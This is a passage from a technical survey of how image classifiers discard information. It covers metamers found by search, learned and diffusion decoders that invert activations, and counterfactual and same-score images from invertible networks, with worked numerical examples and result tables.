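Pushing the pixels away from the reference mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer changed texture and colour, and pushing a late layer changed the object's pose or the number of objects. The researchers showed the images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each. People recognised the late-layer images most often for a standard ResNet-50, and the pixel-level images most often for an adversarially trained one.

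Standard networks recognised 77.9% of the late-layer images from the standard ResNet-50, compared with 31.0% of its late-layer metamers. For the adversarially trained network, they recognised more of the metamers (99.4%) than of the other images (72.1%).

These figures don't show that distant same-response images are naturally more recognisable. A late-layer metamer has to match about 25,000 activations, while Stretch-and-Squeeze tries to preserve only one response and lets the other 999 logits change freely. Stretch-and-Squeeze also makes its pictures with an image generator trained on natural-looking images, which favours recognisable results.

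### Matching several networks at once

If a metamer exploits a peculiarity of one network, other networks should respond differently to it. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for metamers that matched several networks at once, switching between networks every ten steps for 40,000 steps. With four convolutional networks, late-layer metamers remained recognisable. The paper reports an average late-layer accuracy of 41.9% for the networks that judged the pictures, compared with less than 20% in most of its earlier experiments, but it didn't test people. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks recognised poorly.

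Matching two networks' scores at once gives clearer pictures because fewer images match both. For example, if one network's score is x₁ + x₂ and another's is x₁ − x₂, each network gives the same score to a whole line of inputs, but only one input matches a given pair of scores. The search therefore shows only what both networks ignore. It misses what just one of them ignores, which we would want to know before using that network.

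Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured how much such invariances differ between designs. They used features from 80 image classifiers, in 15 families, to predict people's brain responses to photographs, then generated 9,000 metamers that preserved one family's predictions. Within that family, the change in predicted response averaged 9% of the typical squared difference between two unrelated images. In other families, it averaged 41%.

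Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in graph networks, which classify items connected by links. On Cora, a collection of papers linked by citations, they kept the links fixed and searched for new word features that produced the same first-layer activations. For a standard graph network, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, but 96.4% of the predicted labels stayed the same. It is harder to call this a fault than it is with a wrongly labelled digit, because nobody knows the correct topic of a paper with artificial word features.

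When they changed the links instead, only about 80% of the labels stayed the same, even though the new graphs were almost identical to the originals by their measure. They suggest that such metamers don't exist for these networks. A failed search is weak evidence for that, especially since gradient descent has to treat links as if they could vary continuously, when they are either present or absent.

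### When resistance to small changes goes too far

Tramèr and colleagues made their images without searching any particular network. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they shifted and rotated training images of other digits and chose the result closest to the original. They then altered the original to look more like that image, within a limit on the size of the change. In one version, successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average, and people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images.

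They then tested several classifiers on images that people had given a new label. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people.

| Classifier | A few pixels changed | Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 27% | 5% | 19% |
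| Binary-ABS, a different defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary classifier made many mistakes, but every defended one did worse. Some percentages are based on few images, because the automated method changed people's label for only 21 of 100 digits at the 0.3 limit. But a second experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, supports the pattern. Agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even at limits below 0.1 it was lower than for an ordinary network. Shifting and rotating the training images improved agreement, but not to the ordinary network's level.

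This is consistent with the metamer results, where adversarial training made the pictures more recognisable. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer everywhere within a certain distance of each training image. The network therefore responds less to faint patterns, and a search has to produce something visible to match its activations. But if the region around a "3" also contains images of a "5", the network learns to ignore the difference between the two digits as well.

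The size of the region probably matters. The ResNet-50 was adversarially trained to resist changes with a total length of 3, whereas Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet example in which a change of length 19 replaces the object with a pineapple. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because even small limits did some harm on MNIST.

### Changes that need no search

In a fully connected network, we can find some same-score images directly. The first layer multiplies the pixels by a weight matrix, so adding any vector in that matrix's null space to the image doesn't change the layer's output or anything computed from it. If the first layer has 100 units and the image has 784 pixels, the null space has at least 684 dimensions.

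*What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes how Li and Short used this to disguise images by replacing the part of each picture that lies in the null space. This made the pictures unrecognisable to people but left the network's classifications the same. The match is exact in principle, and once we know the null space, disguising each picture takes one projection.

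This finds only what the first layer removes, which may be nothing. The first layer of ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 numbers, so it need not lose any input direction. The first few layers of Mahendran and Vedaldi's network were also close to invertible.

Bradshaw distinguishes changes that leave the output the same for every input (the "stabilizer") from changes that leave it the same for one particular input (that input's "null fiber"). The second set contains the first and can be much larger. For example, if the score is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), adding (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 1) gives (1.5, 0.5) and leaves the score at 2. Adding it to (1, −1) gives (1.5, −1.5) and raises the score from 1 to 1.5, so the change is in the null fiber of (1, 1) but not in the stabilizer.

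This example is a counterexample to Bradshaw's statement that the two sets coincide for ReLU networks when the changes are additions to the input. The network's first weight matrix leaves both inputs unchanged, so its null space contains only zero, yet some changes at (1, 1) have no effect. A method that uses only the first weight matrix would miss them. Metamers generally depend on the image in this way, so a change that works for one photograph usually won't work when added to another.

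For a single smooth score, Bradshaw finds such changes with Newton's method. Each step makes the smallest change that would remove the mismatch if the score were linear. In the two-number example, starting from (3, 0), three steps bring the logit from 9 to 3.95, then 3.05, then 3.00. Bradshaw estimates that the search takes about ten model evaluations in total. Matching 1,000 logits this way would normally take about 1,000 backward passes per step, so it would save little computation compared with 3,000 steps of Adam.

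### Search or inversion

An approximate match is enough to show that a classifier makes a mistake. If an image of a "7" gets nearly the same scores as a "3", the classifier still makes the wrong decision, and running the image through the network confirms it. But an approximate match doesn't establish that two images are indistinguishable to the classifier, because a later model that takes the scores as input could use the small remaining difference to tell them apart.

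Search reaches less of a logit pre-image than an invertible classifier does. Changing an invertible classifier's nuisance variables can reach the entire pre-image, while a search finds one point per run, and many points may be unreachable from the usual starting images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* collected 500 images per layer that strongly activated the output for "chickadee", a small bird. By one estimate, each collection varied in only about 10 to 30 dimensions, whereas the set of all images with one fixed response should have about 150,527. A small sample can make the estimate too low, but the generator that produced the images has only 4,096 inputs, so they can't vary in more dimensions than that.

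If a search finds no image of a fire engine with the scores of an ambulance, such an image may still exist. It is also hard to rule out with an invertible network, because nobody can check every combination of values for its 149,528 nuisance variables. Either method can still establish a fault by finding one clear example.

Search is better suited to studying a particular classifier already in use. Training an invertible substitute would give exact swaps, but the substitute may discard different information, as the comparison between families suggests. A search examines the actual network, including any faults the substitute wouldn't share.

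## Learned decoders: typical images instead of arbitrary ones

A search has to start again for every image, and the result depends on where it starts. A learned decoder avoids this. It is a second network, trained on many photographs and their activations, that turns activations back into a picture. The difficulty, as Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out, is that the inverse usually isn't unique, because many images share the same activations. The decoder therefore has to favour some of these images, and it learns which ones from the photographs.

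### One picture per representation

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Each decoder minimised the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. For activations h, the best possible answer by this measure is

f(h) = E[x | h],

the average of all natural images x with those activations, weighted by how common each one is. They call it the expected pre-image. Once trained, a decoder needs about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

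The average of several matching images may not match. In the two-number network with the logit x₂ + x₁², suppose half of all real inputs with a logit of 3 are (1, 2) and the other half are (−1, 2). The decoder returns (0, 2), which has a logit of 2. This gives a squared error of 1 for every such input, whereas always returning (1, 2) would give an error of 0 for half of them and 4 for the other half, or 2 on average. In photographs, averaging blurs the areas where the matching images differ.

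The blur is informative because any detail that stays sharp must be common to nearly all the photographs that fit the activations. The decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's 1,000 class scores. Most of this detail came from the scores of classes outside the top five. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, they could still recover the colour from the scores.

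A decoder can also add details that the activations don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures, but the decoders often coloured grass and sky correctly because they had learned the usual colours of both. The blue apple is therefore better evidence than the red one that the activations contain colour, since a decoder given only the label "apple" would not produce a blue one.

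They also measured how much of the lost detail is due to training AlexNet to classify. When they let AlexNet's weights adapt to reconstruction while keeping its layer sizes fixed, the reconstruction error from the higher layers fell considerably. So those layers could hold more detail than the classifier kept.

A year later, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) distinguished two possible aims for a decoder, recovering the original image and finding any image with the right activations. In the two-number example, always answering (1, 2) gives the right activations every time but recovers the original input only half the time, and always answering (0, 2) does neither.

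Their new decoder had a loss with three parts. The first compared the pixels of the reconstruction and the original, and the second compared the activations the two images produce in a fixed network. The third came from a discriminator, a network trained to tell reconstructions from photographs while the decoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. The table shows the errors for AlexNet's first fully connected layer as percentages of the average distance between two unrelated images.

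| Method | Error in the image | Error in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder, three-part loss | 55% | 48% |

The pixel-only decoder gets closest to the original image, but its blurry pictures produce activations almost as far from the original's as those of an unrelated photograph. The search produces pictures that match the original's activations closely but its pixels poorly. The decoder trained with the three-part loss is a compromise between the two, and its pictures look much more natural than theirs.

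### Drawing many pictures

All of these decoders return one picture, so they can't show how much the matching images vary. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered giving the decoder a random input as well, but their loss would not have rewarded it for using that input. The training data also contain only one image for each list of activations.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a decoder to output probabilities instead. It generates a picture one value at a time, and each value depends on the activations and on the values already drawn:

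p(x | h) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, h).

For a logit of 3 in the two-number example, such a model would first choose 1 or −1 for x₁ with equal probability, then 2 for x₂. It would return (1, 2) or (−1, 2) but never their average.

Nash and colleagues show the advantage with affNIST, a dataset of randomly moved and distorted MNIST digits. One classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each channel over the whole image. A decoder with a squared-error loss produced a shapeless blur from a later layer of this classifier. Nash and colleagues' samples showed the digit in many places but with the same style and orientation, so the layer had kept those and lost the position.

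The probabilities also give a lower limit on how much information the layer keeps. I(x;h) is at least H(x) minus the decoder's cross-entropy, by the same kind of inequality as for probes. Without global pooling, the limit was about 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) higher, which is roughly the information needed to pick one of 86 equally likely positions.

Nash and colleagues also found that this limit rose and then fell while an ordinary ReLU classifier learned MNIST, as the information bottleneck account predicts. But the limit can also fall because the activations become harder to decode, so this result doesn't settle the dispute about compression.

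The samples were checked by running them back through the classifier. For the fully connected layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a sample's activations differed from the target by 0.74 on average, while those of the nearest training photograph differed by 0.53. In the first convolutional layer, the samples were about ten times closer to the target than the nearest photograph was. The samples therefore match the target well for early layers but only roughly for deep ones.

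Teterwak and colleagues worked with the logits of full-sized ImageNet classifiers. Their decoder is a generator that receives the 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers, and it produces pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Its discriminator gives a picture x with logits l the score

D(x, l) = (w + Wl)ᵀ Ψ(x),

where Ψ(x) is a list of learned features. The w term judges whether the picture looks real, and the Wl term judges whether it fits the logits.

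The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, and people could often recognise the object. They did not reliably preserve exact positions, the number of objects, or whether the scene was mirrored. Changing the random numbers while keeping the logits fixed mainly altered pose, size and position, and often flipped the picture left to right. The classifiers had probably learned to ignore mirroring because their training images included mirrored copies.

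Four people compared pairs of reconstructions of 64 images and chose the one in each pair that was closer to the original. They preferred the adversarially trained ResNet's reconstructions to the standard ResNet's in 76.5% of comparisons. That difference is clear even with so few people, but their 52.7% preference for the standard ResNet's reconstructions over those from the Inception network could easily be chance.

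The logits contain some information that can't affect the decision. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but for the adversarially trained ResNet it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. When Teterwak and colleagues brightened photographs, the logits shifted in a corresponding way, so these logits encode brightness in a form that doesn't affect the softmax output.

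### Adding an invertible network to an ordinary classifier

Decoders with random inputs can show what a layer leaves undetermined, but they have no variable that records what one particular image lost. The simplified readout provides such a variable, z_n, but requires replacing the classifier. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) proposed keeping the classifier and adding an invertible network that translates a layer's activations into separate factors, such as digit and colour. This network can't show what the layer discarded, because it only rearranges the information in the activations.

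Rombach and colleagues added the missing part. Their method has three components:

- The classifier under study, which stays fixed. For an image x, its chosen layer gives the activations h = Φ(x).
- An autoencoder, which is an encoder E and a decoder D trained together so that D(E(x)) looks like x. In most of the experiments, the code u = E(x) has 128 numbers.
- A conditional invertible network t, which computes v = t(u | h). For any fixed h, it maps u to v and back without loss.

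The code u describes the whole picture, including what the classifier's layer kept. The variable v should hold only the information in u that is missing from h. For example, if h determines a dog's breed, v should describe the dog's pose and the lawn behind it.

The network t consists of 20 blocks made of coupling layers. Each coupling layer gives h to its inner networks as an extra input:

y₁ = x₁ · s(x₂, h) + m(x₂, h)

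The inverse only repeats s and m with the same h, so h can come from any classifier, invertible or not.

Training makes v follow a standard bell curve in each of its coordinates, whatever h is. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of the code:

p(u | h) = p(v | h) / |det ∇t⁻¹(v | h)|, where v = t(u | h).

The determinant is the factor by which t⁻¹ expands volume near v. Suppose u and v are single numbers and, for one image, t⁻¹(v | h) = 4 + 2v. The standard bell curve is about 0.40 high at v = 0. The inverse stretches the curve by a factor of 2, so the density at u = 4 is 0.40 / 2 = 0.20. If the inverse for another image is 10 + 0.5v, the activations determine u more closely, and varying v changes the picture less.

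Training maximises this density over real images, which means minimising

½‖t(u | h)‖² − log |det ∇t(u | h)|,

leaving out a constant. The first term pulls v towards zero, and the second prevents t from shrinking everything to a point.

To draw pictures that fit an image's activations, one follows four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and record h.
2. Draw v at random from the standard bell curve.
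3. Compute u = t⁻¹(v | h).
4. Decode the picture D(u).

In the example, drawing v = 1 gives u = 6 for the first image and 10.5 for the second. Repeating steps 2 to 4 shows what varies and what stays the same.

If training succeeds completely, v is independent of h, whereas ordinary training of an invertible classifier does nothing to make z_n independent of the logits. But independence would not make either v or z_n unique.

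Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's method, which they rebuilt with their own decoder design and trained on the same animal photographs. They scored both with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of another network's features on generated and real pictures. A lower score is better because it means the statistics are more alike.

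| AlexNet layer | Rombach and colleagues | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Logits | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The difference is small in the earlier layers and largest where the activations determine the least about the image. The older method has to produce a single picture from those activations, while the new one can sample the missing details at random. But FID measures only how realistic the pictures are as a group. A decoder that returned random animal photographs, whatever the activations were, would get an excellent score, so the table doesn't show that the samples fit the activations.

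### Glasses, textures and colours

Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a network that recognises people by giving photographs of the same person similar outputs. They sampled 250 images for each of 100 faces at several layers. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and samples from the deeper layers showed the face in different poses, which is desirable in a face recogniser. But if the person wore glasses, the glasses remained visible at every layer, because FaceNet encoded them as part of the person's identity.

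The samples alone show only that information about glasses survives. To test whether this information affects FaceNet's output, Rombach and colleagues edited the glasses in the autoencoder's code, decoded the new picture and ran it through FaceNet. The output changed more when they edited glasses or gender than when they edited other attributes, such as age or a smile. They conclude that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses. This is good evidence, although an edit can also change features that tend to appear with glasses in the training photographs.

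They also compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on copies in which an artistic style had replaced the original textures. They gave both networks unusual pictures and decoded the activations just before the logits.

The ordinary network's activations produced pictures of the corresponding animal when the input was a patch of texture with no object in it, but something unrecognisable when the input was a stylised photograph that kept the animal's shape. The second network's activations preserved shape well enough to turn sketches into realistic animals.

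This supports the view that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Wolff and Wolff found no strong preference for texture once they controlled for the size and variability of each cue. The two results are compatible because ImageNet does not control for either.

A third experiment tracked a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned to recognise digits with random colours. A second invertible network, of the kind Esser and colleagues introduced, translated the codes into digit, digit colour and background colour. The table shows how much of the variation in two of these factors the classifier's activations explained.

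| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Most of the colour seems to have disappeared before the classifier's last step. The classifier could have kept the colour until then and ignored it only in that step, as an invertible classifier must. Some colour may also have remained in a form that the decoder had not learned to use.

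### Where the exactness goes

The whole procedure isn't exactly invertible, even though the network t is, because the autoencoder reduces the 49,152 numbers in a 128 by 128 pixel picture to a code of 128 numbers. If the code leaves out a faint pattern, the pattern can't appear in v, even if the classifier responds to it strongly. Rombach and colleagues therefore describe the encoder as only "approximately complete".

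The density is also an estimate. If t hasn't fully learned how u depends on h, some samples won't match the activations, and some pictures that do match will come up too rarely. But with the simplified readout, changing z_n can't change the logits, however badly the network was trained.

Teterwak and colleagues measured the combined effect for their own decoder by running its reconstructions back through the classifier. For originals that it had classified correctly, the adversarially trained ResNet gave the reconstruction the same class only 54% of the time, and the standard ResNet did so 49.3% of the time. Around half of these reconstructions therefore lie outside even the argmax pre-image, which requires only the same decision. They match the scores they came from poorly, even though they can look very much like the originals.

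### Diffusion models as decoders

Newer decoders use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) kept an existing diffusion model fixed and trained an added network to steer it with a classifier's activations. They used the last activations that still have a spatial layout, and tested 10,000 reconstructions for each of three classifiers. They also trained versions that received only the average of each channel. The table shows how often the classifier gave the reconstruction the same top class as the original.

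| Classifier | Full activations | Averages only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

The second column shows that a failed reconstruction can be misleading. ResNet-50 computes its logits from these averages alone, so a perfect decoder would have matched the top class every time. The 22% match rate therefore reflects a weakness of the decoder rather than missing information.

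A matching classification can be misleading too. ResNet-50 gave the original's top class to 77% of the pictures decoded from SwinV2's activations, but to only 63% of those decoded from its own. The SwinV2 pictures probably resembled the originals more closely, so any good classifier would tend to give them the same class as the originals.

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, steer a diffusion model toward pictures that produce target activations. At each step, their method estimates the finished picture, computes the classifier's activations for that estimate and adjusts the next step to reduce their squared distance from the target. It needs no training for a new classifier, but each picture takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

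For 200 photographs and the last layer before ResNet-50's logits, the average squared distance between the decoded picture's activations and the target activations was 8.6. The nearest other photograph in a large collection was at 71 on average, and pictures from RCDM, an earlier diffusion decoder, were at 277. RCDM's pictures look plausible, but the method has no step that checks whether they have the right activations.

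The pictures matched more closely but were not always realistic. Three students rated the new method's pictures, and 17.1% of their ratings were "unrecognisable". Some pictures with almost the right activations showed distorted animals. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that these pictures reveal flaws in the network under study, such as low sensitivity to anatomy. The guidance may also have pushed the diffusion model away from natural images, as happens in a plain search.

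### Possible images and probable ones

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* concluded from its ImageNet swaps that logits capture only a small fraction of what people see in a picture, yet Teterwak and colleagues recovered rich scenes from logits. The choice of network doesn't explain this seeming conflict, because researchers used search to find images with the same scores in a standard ResNet-152, the design that Teterwak and colleagues used.

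This happens because a pre-image can contain very different pictures while nearly all of its probability lies on similar ones. Suppose exactly 1,000 pictures produce a certain list of logits. Ten are ordinary photographs of a red fire engine on a street, and each accounts for 9.9% of the cases in which these logits occur. The other 990 show ladybirds, teapots and other things, with faint patterns that happen to give the same logits. Together they account for the remaining 1%, so each occurs about once in 100,000 cases.

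A decoder that samples correctly returns a fire engine 99% of the time, and an averaging decoder returns a slightly blurred fire engine. But 99% of the pictures in the pre-image show something else, and a swap can return any of them. If B is one of the ladybirds, or close to one, the swap may well produce a ladybird with the logits of a fire engine.

Mutual information depends on how probable each picture is. Once we know the logits, about 3.5 bits of uncertainty about the picture remain, whereas 1,000 equally likely pictures would leave about 10. The logits can therefore contain a lot of information about ordinary photographs even though their pre-image includes almost anything. The swaps show only that other pictures can produce the same logits.

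Teterwak and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they slightly changed a photograph of a fire engine so that a standard ResNet misclassified it. People would still see a fire engine in the altered photograph, but the image decoded from its logits had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like one. The decoder returned something else because ordinary photographs with similar logits show other things.

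The methods therefore answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Swap in an invertible classifier | Which image has exactly A's logits and B's nuisance variables? |
| Search in an ordinary classifier | Can we find an image, however unusual, with nearly the same activations? |
| Averaging decoder | What do natural images with these activations have in common? |
| Sampling decoder | Which natural images probably produced these activations? |

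A sampling decoder is the better choice for learning what a classifier usually keeps about a photograph. It is a poor way to look for faults that someone could exploit, because an attacker can choose the one picture in 100,000. The decoder's probabilities also depend on its training photographs. If ladybirds with that faint pattern became common, the decoder would keep drawing fire engines until someone retrained it, and the classifier's pre-image would not change.

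## Moving across the decision and along it: counterfactual and same-score images

Same-score images show what a classifier ignores. To see what it responds to, we can look for a similar image with a different score, called a counterfactual. An invertible network with a linear readout can produce both kinds of image from the same features.

### Two kinds of step

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes. An invertible network φ turns the image x into features z = φ(x), and a linear readout computes a single score,

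f(x) = wᵀz + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. To reach a new score s, we add a change δ to the features such that wᵀδ = s − f(x). Many changes satisfy this. Each has a part along w and a part at right angles to it, and the second part makes the change longer without affecting the score. The shortest change therefore lies entirely along w:

δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖².

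Running the network backwards from z + δ gives the counterfactual image. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues made counterfactuals this way in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). A step of αw changes the score by exactly α‖w‖², while a step at right angles to w, in the readout's null space, leaves it unchanged.

We can try both steps with the two-number network z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ + x₁². Let w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The input (1, 2) has features (1, 3) and score 3 + 12 − 5 = 10. To bring the score to 0, where the decision changes, we add −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6) to the features. They become (−0.2, 1.4), and the inverse gives the input (−0.2, 1.36).

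Moving the features along (4, −3), which is at right angles to w, keeps the score at 10. Subtracting a quarter of this vector from (1, 3) gives the features (0, 3.75). The inverse gives the input (0, 3.75), whose score is 15 − 5 = 10.

The step along w changes the score by exactly the intended amount, but it is the shortest such step only in feature space. The counterfactual (−0.2, 1.36) is about 1.4 away from the original input, while (0, 1.25) also has a score of 0 and is only 1.25 away. The formula also doesn't account for whether the new image looks natural.

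### Isofactuals

With 150,528 features, there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to w, far too many to look through. In earlier work, Sixt and other researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the features of real images vary most, and called the resulting same-score images "isofactuals". A principal direction e may change the score, but we can prevent this by subtracting its part along w:

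v = e − (wᵀe / ‖w‖²) w.

In the example, e = (0, 1) gives v = (0, 1) − 4/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.48, 0.36), and 3 × (−0.48) + 4 × 0.36 = 0, so inverting z + βv for several values of β gives a row of images with the same score. One row might show a face turning, and another might show the light changing.

A swap replaces everything the classifier ignores with values from another image. Isofactuals change the ignored variables along one direction at a time, by as much as we like, starting with the directions PCA ranks highest. PCA ranks directions by how much real images vary in the features rather than the pixels, so a visible difference that the network has strongly contracted, such as the colour of the background, may rank thousands of places down. As with swaps, a different arrangement of the ignored variables would give different pictures.

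### ECINN: stepping between class averages

With more than two classes, we also have to choose which class to move towards. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, start from an invertible classifier that has a learned centre for each class and picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. They run the training images through it once, group them by predicted class, and average the features of each group. To change an image from class p to class q, they add a multiple of the difference between the two averages, m_p and m_q, and run the network backwards:

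x̂ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + α(m_q − m_p)).

This method takes one forward and one backward pass, while some search methods evaluate the classifier a thousand times. Hvilshøj and colleagues make two pictures for each target class. The "tipping-point" picture lies exactly on the boundary between the two classes, at a value α₀ that they calculate directly. The "convincing" picture lies beyond the boundary, at α₁ = α₀ + 0.8(1 − α₀) in the conference version. This rule of thumb reached the target class in practice but isn't guaranteed to.

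Suppose the learned centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0), the averages are (0, 0) and (4, 2), and an image has the features (1, 1). The boundary is where the first feature equals 2. Moving the image along the difference between the averages, (4, 2), reaches the boundary at α₀ = 0.25, where the features are (2, 1.5). The convincing picture is further along the same line, at α₁ = 0.85, and has the features (4.4, 2.7).

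The shortest step to the boundary would have ended at (2, 1). ECINN's step also raises the second feature by 0.5, which does not affect the choice between these two classes. The method can therefore change things in the picture that the classifier ignores.

Hvilshøj and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out backgrounds and poses, leaving only what distinguishes the classes. They tested this on a version of MNIST with random labels, in which a white pixel near the top left corner indicates the class and the digit is irrelevant. In the counterfactuals, the pixel moved and the digit stayed the same. On ordinary MNIST, a narrow, tilted "1" became a narrow, tilted "0".

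But averaging can't remove anything that differs between the classes on average. When they applied ECINN to a lipstick classifier, the pictures changed across the whole face, almost exactly as they did for a heavy-makeup classifier. They conclude that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup in general, which may be right. But people who wear lipstick often wear other makeup too, so the averages could differ across the whole face even if the classifier used only the lips. Stepping along the line between the classifier's own centres would be a better test.

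### Searching in better coordinates

These methods need an invertible classifier. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain ordinary classifiers by adding a separate invertible network, a normalising flow, which they train to model how probable different images are. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and the flow g is one from its own coordinates z to images. They start from the coordinates of the original image and repeatedly take a small step that raises the classifier's probability for the target class t:

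z ← z + λ ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z.

They stop when the probability is high enough. Following the gradient in the pixels instead usually changes the decision by adding noise too faint for a person to notice.

The flow helps because it rescales each step. If J is the derivative of g, a small step in z changes the pixels by about λJJᵀ∇f_t, where ∇f_t is the ordinary pixel gradient. Suppose natural images vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, so J scales these directions by 1 and 0.01. A pixel gradient of (1, 10) points mostly in the direction where images hardly vary. Multiplying by JJᵀ turns it into (1, 0.001), which points almost entirely in the direction where they vary a lot.

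Because the flow is invertible, noisy adversarial images still have coordinates in it, but these are far from the original image's coordinates. On photographs of faces, simple classifiers tended to assign the counterfactuals to the target class, but not the adversarial images. Dombrowski and her co-authors also describe approximate versions, which can lose some information but work on larger images.

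Counterfactuals can show things that a heatmap of important pixels can't. If every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square, a classifier might use size instead of shape. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a heatmap would only highlight the object, whereas counterfactuals would show larger squares and smaller circles. But the flow, as well as the classifier, influences which changes appear, much as an image prior does in a search.

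### Valid, small or realistic

In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021), Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent compared ECINN with two search methods on the task of adding or removing makeup in photographs of faces. They measured the size of a change as the sum of the absolute pixel changes plus the length of the change. They measured realism with a version of FID, for which lower is better.

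| Method | Reached the target class | Size of change | Realism score | Second classifier agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in the pixels | 96.1% | 147 | 206 | 82.8% |
| Search guided by an autoencoder | 81.1% | 344 | 484 | 32.8% |
| ECINN | 99.3% | 684 | 98 | 89.9% |

ECINN's pictures were the most realistic but changed the most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ECINN explained its own invertible classifier while the other two explained an ordinary one. Still, it shows why a small change is a poor goal by itself. In one MNIST example, the goal was to turn a "7" into a "9", but the picture with roughly a tenth of the change still looked like a "7".

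A flow's estimate of how probable a picture is can also be misleading. In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) search an autoencoder's latent space and use a flow to reward probable codes. On MNIST, this raised the estimated probability but made the changes slightly larger. On faces, an older method called REVISE got the highest estimated probability of the three methods compared, but by far the worst FID (443, against 105 and 124 for the other two).

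### Generative classifiers: modelling every final variable

The classifier behind ECINN comes from Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the image. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image is given each class, then uses Bayes' rule to get the class probabilities. Here, the features of each class y follow a bell curve around a centre μ_y, so

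log p(x | y) = −½‖z − μ_y‖² + log |det J| + constant,

where J is now the derivative of z with respect to the image.

Every final variable contributes to ‖z − μ_y‖², so the model doesn't set aside any block of coordinates. The choice between classes still depends on only a few directions, but the probability of the image depends on every direction. Suppose two classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Images with the features (0, 0) and (0, 10) both get 50:50 class probabilities. But the squared distance to each centre is 4 for the first image and 104 for the second, so the first fits both classes moderately well and the second fits neither.

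Training has to balance modelling the images against separating the classes. If it only makes each image probable under its own class, nothing pushes the image away from the other classes' centres, so the centres tend to collapse together and the network classifies badly. Ardizzone and his co-authors therefore add a term that rewards separation, with an adjustable weight. They compared networks with equal numbers of parameters on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions.

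| Network | Error | Largest calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier, both aims | 10.27% | 3.25 points |
| Same network, separation only | 8.72% | 13.94 points |
| Generative classifier, no separation term | 61.75% | 30.58 points |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 9.22% | 16.68 points |
| ResNet | 6.51% | 29.29 points |

The balanced version was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet, but its confidence was much more reliable. It can also generate images of each class. For frogs it produced only frog-like textures, which Ardizzone and colleagues take to mean that it recognises frogs by texture alone.

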